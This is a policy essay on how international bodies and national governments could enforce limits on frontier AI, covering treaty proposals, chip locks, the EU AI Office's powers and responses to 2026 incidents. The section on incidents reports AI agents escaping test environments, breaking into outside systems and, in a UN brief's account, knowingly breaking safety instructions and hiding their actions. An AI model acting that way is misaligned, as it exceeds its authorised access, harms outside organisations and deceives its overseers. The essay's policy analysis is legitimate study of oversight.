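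Under MIRI's proposed treaty, when a member country raises a concern, the accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Council can then vote for a challenge inspection, which requires the country to open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive about a week after the training run is discovered, with two months of the run still to go.

The accused country has several ways to delay an inspection. The Council needs ten of its 15 members present, so the accused and five allies could prevent a vote by staying away. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors, although the agency is supposed to keep lists of acceptable names ready. If the government refuses entry, the Council can declare a violation and call for sanctions, which each member must then impose itself. The only remaining option is the Protective Actions, which would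 target a site belonging to a country with nuclear weapons.

MIRI's annotated draft treats the creation of superintelligence as comparable in danger to a large nuclear war, so a government that believed this could rationally risk a war to prevent it. The threat works only if the leaders on both sides believe this too, a weakness it shares with the Baruch Plan of 1946. A president who thinks the danger of superintelligence is 5%, or who suspects that the rival is only building AI for office work, is unlikely to attack a nuclear power.

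### Locks on the chips

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, and concludes that the great powers would have few material reasons to comply. Their main reason would be to avoid damaging their reputations. Finke also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which the members hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt a rival's development by withholding its key.

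Belfield explains that such a lock might use a small extra processor on each chip. The processor would need a new electronic certificate at regular intervals, and without one the chip would slow down or stop. In the imaginary breach, the other members would withhold the certificate on day 30 and the run would end that day, without the need for a vote, sanctions or a missile strike.

This is the only proposal that could stop a permanent member without its cooperation at the time. The permanent members seem unlikely to agree to it, because a rival with the key could shut down AI that runs a country's hospitals and banks, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several countries to turn their keys together would reduce the danger of blackmail, but it would also let an ally of the offender block the shutdown. Older chips have no such lock, and a government with a good laboratory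 might remove it from new ones. Finke assumes for the rest of the paper that no such system exists.

### What the bombing of Iran implies

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* in June 2025, during the Israeli attack on Iran. He says that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA largely had comparable access and was seen as neutral, and almost nobody disputed its main findings about Iran, yet the bombing continued.

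Brundage still supports an agency for AI. Most governments want to keep AI from running out of control or helping terrorists make biological weapons, and audits against a few minimum standards could reassure them that their rivals were not ignoring these dangers. But an inspectorate cannot settle what to do about a government that thinks breaking the rules will make it safer.

Two of Brundage's points suggest that AI rules would be harder to enforce than nuclear ones. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but even American and Israeli intelligence disagreed about whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. An AI agency could probably track the ten largest data centres, but it would struggle to track the top thousand, or to detect that a company had quietly switched off a safety feature to speed up research.

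Enforcement also depends on breakout time, the period between a decision to cheat and the dangerous result. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year, which left time to negotiate. For AI it might be months, but Brundage thinks it could conceivably be hours or even seconds. MIRI's procedure takes a week, which would be quick if breakout took months but too slow if it took hours. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually speed up the process, though nobody knows how well they would work.

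Events in Iran since then are a further warning about using force, because inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium after the attacks. Bombing a data centre would destroy the chips, but a copy of the model's weights might already be elsewhere, and the government would have no more reason to let anyone look for it.

### Would the leading countries agree?

All these designs need the United States and China to accept limits on themselves, or at least not to sabotage limits on others. When an interviewer asked the US vice president, JD Vance, whether his country would pause if the risks became intolerable, he replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know", explaining that China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses his answer to illustrate the assurance dilemma, in which even a good agreement is dangerous to a country that cannot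 tell whether its rival is complying.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone. The invented scores below show what each outcome is worth to one government, with higher numbers being better.

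| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 1 |

Racing alone scores only 3 here because the winner might lose control of what it builds. If the rival holds back with probability c, holding back is worth 4c on average and racing is worth 3c + (1 − c), or 2c + 1. Holding back is therefore better when c is above one half. Inspections can help a great deal because they are meant to make each side more confident that the other will hold back.

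Suppose that racing alone would bring lasting military dominance and is worth 5. Racing then scores 5c + (1 − c), or 4c + 1, which is always more than the 4c from stopping. Inspections no longer help, because the government would race even if it were certain that its rival had stopped. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, similarly argues that the leading country has no incentive to join a warning system if a large lead would be decisive and permanent.

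The argument therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and propose starting with less demanding steps, such as exchanging information. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons fits this finding, since the United States kept its nuclear weapons. Advanced AI does not yet seem to have a comparable substitute.

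American sceptics also doubt China's motives. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) published an article arguing that China favours arms control for AI because it is behind and intends to cheat, while American courts would make American companies comply. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable. The risk of cheating is a good argument against a treaty without inspections, but a weaker one against a treaty that includes them. A country that is behind may also have an honest interest in limits as well as a selfish one.

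*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a 2025 report from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, calls instead for a system centred on the United Nations. It describes export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that makes countries less able and less willing to cooperate. It also presents China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a contribution to global governance. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had also helped write the certification proposal. Under such a system, coercion would presumably still go through the Security Council, where China has a veto.

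A researcher from the Moscow State Institute of International Relations contributed to the same report, but the Russian government has been wary of new rules. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia prefers to discuss them in a forum that works by consensus, where it can block any text. A council that could outvote Russia and order inspectors into its military sites within a day is close to what Gromyko rejected in 1946.

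### Could export controls or deterrence do the job?

Some Americans would rather keep their country's lead in AI than share control of the technology. The United States already has export controls, which require neither a treaty nor China's consent, but China can retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* points out that China controls roughly 70% of the world's supply of rare earth minerals and has restricted their export. It adds that Intel, Qualcomm and other American chip companies earned more in China than at home, and that supply chains shifted to avoid earlier tariffs.

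A country might try to deter a rival's dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it, much as MIRI's treaty does, but without a council. Deterrence only works if each side knows what the other is building, so it depends on the monitoring that a treaty would provide. It can also go wrong by accident. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they merely believed that American AI was about to overturn the balance of power. They suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its rivals.

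Neither substitute addresses domestic AI accidents. Export controls on China do not make an American company test its model properly, and a threat of sabotage does little to help a government that has lost control of its own model.

### Sovereignty, secrets and the abuse of power

Governments also dislike giving up the right to change their minds. Finke thinks a treaty that leaves them too little room to do so is more likely to be broken, and recommends letting members leave after four months' notice. The fastest builders have taken about that long to complete a frontier data centre, so members could respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Four months is fairly short, as nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier survey required at least that much notice. MIRI proposes twelve months' notice and compulsory disarmament, which would protect the other members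 far more, but fewer governments would sign.

Finke responds to the objection about sovereignty by arguing that governments gave up a good deal of it under the NPT because they were frightened. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Governments that feared AI as much might accept similar inspections, though the nuclear powers accepted very few.

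Companies and armed forces both worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets, and suggests that AI inspectors should check only randomly chosen chips, to see whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted closer scrutiny under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But a missile is much harder to smuggle out than a model's weights, which fit on a portable drive.

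An agency with real power could abuse it. Scher and colleagues admit that authoritarian governments might misuse central data centres and lists of researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That argument is convincing only to people who expect superintelligence soon. The power to track scientists would be dangerous immediately, and the treaty's safeguards against misuse of force apply mostly after force has been used. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that inspectors had looked for and not found. Under MIRI's draft, a government with equally poor evidence could destroy a foreign data centre before explaining its reasons to the Council.

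The Oxford paper reconsiders an older solution, an international monopoly on advanced AI. This would simplify inspection, as the atomic authority proposed in 1946 would have done. But states would give up more sovereignty, and whoever ran the monopoly would have extraordinary power. Belfield suggests a partial version, a joint project run by the United States, its allies and private companies. China would probably see that as an attempt to win the AI race.

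Poorer countries have reason to object to nearly all these plans. A council of two leaves them out, and a ban on chips for countries without approved regulators falls hardest on those that cannot afford a regulator. Belfield accepts that critics may see the same unfairness as in the NPT. The proposed remedy is to share AI's benefits, as the nuclear agency does with nuclear technology. Ho and colleagues warned that this is difficult with AI, because a general-purpose model that helps a hospital may also help an army, and many countries lack the electricity, internet access and trained staff to make much use of it.

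## What powers exist over AI now, and have the incidents of 2026 added any?

None of the proposed AI agencies exists yet. Existing international bodies mostly study or discuss AI. Among them, only the European Union can make a developer hand over information, pay a fine or take a model off the market.

### Bodies that study and discuss

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting at which every government can speak. Both rank lowest on the ordered list of powers because they can collect and assess information but cannot tell anyone what to do. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel released a preliminary report there, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres,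 announced initiatives including a fund for AI and a pledge on child safety, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

Several governments run public institutes that test AI models. These institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU. The network is developing common methods for testing models and documenting the results, which places it among the bodies that set standards, but it cannot make companies follow those methods. Britain's AI Security Institute examines new models, which developers give it access to voluntarily.

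The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council. Governments that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, and must report on what they have done. They need not apply it to national security, and it largely exempts research. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, so once in force it will affect a company only if the company's own government passes a law.

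| Body or agreement | Strongest power | Binding? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assessing evidence | No | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue | Holding discussions | No | Nobody |
| Network of AI institutes | Developing common tests | No | Nobody |
| Council of Europe convention | Receiving reports from governments | On states that ratify it, once in force | National authorities |
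| EU AI Office | Fining developers and ordering models off the EU market | On any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU | The European Commission, subject to the EU's court |

### What the EU can demand

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. This threshold is a fiftieth of the compute used in the largest known training run. The developer of such a model must tell the Commission about it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

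Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that build on one another:

1. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the EU's own panel of 60 scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for the source code.
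3. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The office can also open a dialogue with the developer before it uses the second or third power. If the developer promises a remedy, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million, whichever is higher

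The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring an information request or giving misleading answers as separate grounds for a fine.

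The power to withdraw a model from the EU market may be a stronger threat than the fine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has an annual turnover of €20 billion, 15% of it from the EU. The largest possible fine is €600 million, but losing the EU market would cost €3 billion a year. If the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of being caught and, if caught, a 50% chance of paying the full fine, its expected loss from the fine is €150 million. It might gain more than that by releasing a model a few months early.

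The Act applies regardless of where a company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Although most frontier developers are American or Chinese, the Commission doesn't need either government's consent to fine a company that sells in Europe. But withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop its developer from training or using it in California. The Act also exempts military AI, and it gives the Commission no power over foreign governments.

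The office is small for this work. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, with 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Fines also carry diplomatic risks. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

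### The incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. That summer, an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. The company called the effects minimal and stopped giving models live internet access during internal evaluations.

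The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the Hugging Face break-in the subject of its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published in September 2026. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said that researchers had long warned about a harmful goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The brief draws the immediate lesson that people neglected basic cybersecurity, and the graver one that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

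The rules governments need depend on what caused the incidents. If poor cybersecurity was to blame, governments can require better security for test environments, which few would oppose. If the training methods are at fault, better security will only delay further incidents, and governments would have to consider limits on what companies train. A government that dislikes regulation can accept the first explanation and ignore the second.

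In November an attacker hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that investigations were continuing but that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. If so, people probably misused them, which is a matter for security rules, whereas the July break-in was a safety failure.

### How the EU has used its powers

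The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked more than 30 companies about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that Chinese companies were among them (Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, 2026). An inspectorate that needed China's agreement might have waited years to ask the same questions.

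On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The scientific panel contributed questions. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

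The questions are demanding, and a false answer could cost a company billions. But up to early December, the office's known enforcement actions were requests for information. This is consistent with the European Commission's description of "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. The Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in the same way, opening proceedings within months but imposing no fines in the first year.

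The first legal dispute may be over whether the Act covers the July break-in. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exempts the companies' tests. Virkkunen replies that the law covers a model's whole life. The text partly supports her, because a developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. The exemption would also help a company less if the model being tested was already on sale. Only the EU's court can settle the question, and it probably won't be able to until the Commission imposes a penalty.

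If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers begin too late to address the danger the panel described. An agent that escapes during a test in the United States can reach a computer in Paris before its developer has offered the model to customers in Europe.

The EU also depends on companies to report their own accidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a secure channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). This may become one of the office's better sources, for the same reasons that informants are useful to nuclear inspectors.

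### The United States

The most forceful action against a frontier model in 2026 came before the July break-in. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

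Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the letter followed within about a day. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had been in a public quarrel with the Pentagon since March.

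The government based its order on a 2018 export control law. It is unclear whether that law applies, because when someone abroad types a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded any power Congress had granted.

The shutdown is good evidence that a government can stop a company on its own territory faster than any treaty body could, and without a disaster. But it gives little reason to think the government can do so well, because nobody outside could check whether the danger was real and the government had no milder remedy available. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with proper emergency powers and eventually to let allied countries recognise one another's reviews. The episode also reminded users in other countries that Washington can cut off a service they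 rely on without consulting their governments.

After the summer's incidents, the White House chose a voluntary approach. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a code of conduct on AI safety (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the agreement needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

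The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, might provide a little enforcement. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios reported that it had then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are binding, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. The agency already had the power to pursue companies that deceive their customers. It might therefore bring a case against a developer that advertised its respect for the September code while ignoring it, though the case would be about the advertising more than the model.

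California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state claims that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court could order OpenAI to pay or to change its practices, but only under existing law. A law California passed in 2025 also requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

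Congress has proposals for stronger powers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a full year would cost up to about $91 million, a modest sum for a frontier developer. The bill would still give the United States an office dedicated to judging such cases, which the country lacked in June.

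### Britain

After the DWP attack, Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under security rules, require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raise fines. The government also promised an amendment to review whether its own services should follow the same rules, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

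This is the nearest that the autumn's incidents have come to producing binding law, but the bill predates the attack and is mainly about the organisations that attackers target. It would do little to control how developers train or test their models. Burnham has asked the companies to be open about those risks and has offered them the AI Security Institute's help, but they may decline both.

### Declarations and deadlines

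So far, the international response consists of declarations and proposals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

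Two weeks later Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Its closing call to action, which is not binding, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries. Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, said that participants also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips and an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Combining the requests was sensible, since poorer countries have little reason to join an AI body that offers them only restrictions.

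At the same summit Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with "independent and credible oversight". He suggested that they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He cannot make them negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December, before the deadline. As of late November, governments had not chosen his successor.

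Guterres repeated the appeal to the Security Council the next day and added that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Council had heard from heads of AI companies in September, when Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). The Council could in principle order such licensing under its Chapter VII powers, but it has only held discussions.

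Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". He has proposed four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

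*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham calls Britain an "honest broker" because of its ties with the EU, the United States and China. He will have to overcome the emphasis on national sovereignty in a G20 statement issued in September under the American presidency. That statement is not legally binding, and a compact in the usual G20 form would not be either.

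| Response | Binding? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| US order on two Anthropic models, June | Yes, but one customer challenged it in court | US Commerce Department |
| EU information requests, from August | Yes | European Commission |
| Accord between Trump and AI executives, September | No | Nobody directly |
| G20 statement, September | No | Nobody |
| FTC demands, October | Yes | FTC, through the courts |
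| California's lawsuit, November | Only if the state wins or OpenAI settles | The court |
| Paris Call, November | No | Nobody |
| Bridgetown call to action, November | No | Nobody |
| British cyber security bill | Not until Parliament passes it | British regulators |
| Manchester Compact | Only a proposal | Nobody yet |

All the binding entries rest on powers that a national government or the EU already had.

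### Washington and Beijing

The United States opposes giving international bodies authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected any attempt by such bodies to exert centralised control. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the UN panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, even though the panel can only write reports. Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", but according to Burnham he accepts some of the risks.

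China prefers a system centred on the UN. At home, it already requires developers to register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment. These rules are mostly about political content. They show that Beijing can stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, but not that it would accept foreign inspectors.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was easy to make because neither side had planned otherwise, and neither can check that the other is keeping it. As of early December 2026, the two countries had not agreed on any limits to frontier AI. AFP's report on the Bridgetown summit, published in The Express Tribune, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while both countries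 seek the lead.

### Too little harm, or too little time?

The incidents of 2026 have not given any international body a new power. This is weak evidence against the claim that disasters produce such powers, because none of the incidents was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or even the Torrey Canyon. Nobody is known to have died, and investigators are still working out what happened at the DWP. Most people who heard about the Hugging Face break-in had probably never used the site.

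It is also early for the 2026 incidents to have produced new powers. Even the Chernobyl conventions, which were based on existing guidelines, took five months, and most of the other agreements that followed disasters took between two and eight years. About five months have passed since the July break-in, and no comparable draft is under discussion.

The EU's powers are a better test of the claim, and they count against it. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024, creating powers to inspect and punish before any serious accident with a frontier model. But the conditions were unusually favourable. European governments had let the Commission fine companies in competition cases for decades, so the arrangement was familiar. The EU also has few frontier developers of its own, and most of the cost of the rules falls on foreign companies. In the model of consent used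 earlier, C was low for the EU but is much higher for the United States, which would be opening its leading companies to inspection.

European governments have also delayed some AI rules. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, to December 2027 and August 2028. It took effect in July, the month of the break-in. The amendment did not weaken the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, and added a ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. In September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier models (Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026)), but the Act does not let the Commission limit the pace of training.

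The incidents seem to have affected how governments use their existing powers. The AI Office would probably have written to developers in August anyway, but the summer's events directly prompted its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes. Burnham has said that warnings from people who know the technology made him think again. This is close to what Chatham House would predict, which is that a crisis speeds up existing mechanisms and creates few new ones.

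The Manchester Compact will be a better test of whether governments will agree to new powers than the past five months, because the G20 includes both the United States and China and Britain will have a year to negotiate. Governments have often accepted a duty to report incidents, even without much harm to prompt them. They will find it harder to agree on who chooses the independent experts and what happens when a developer refuses to let those experts in.
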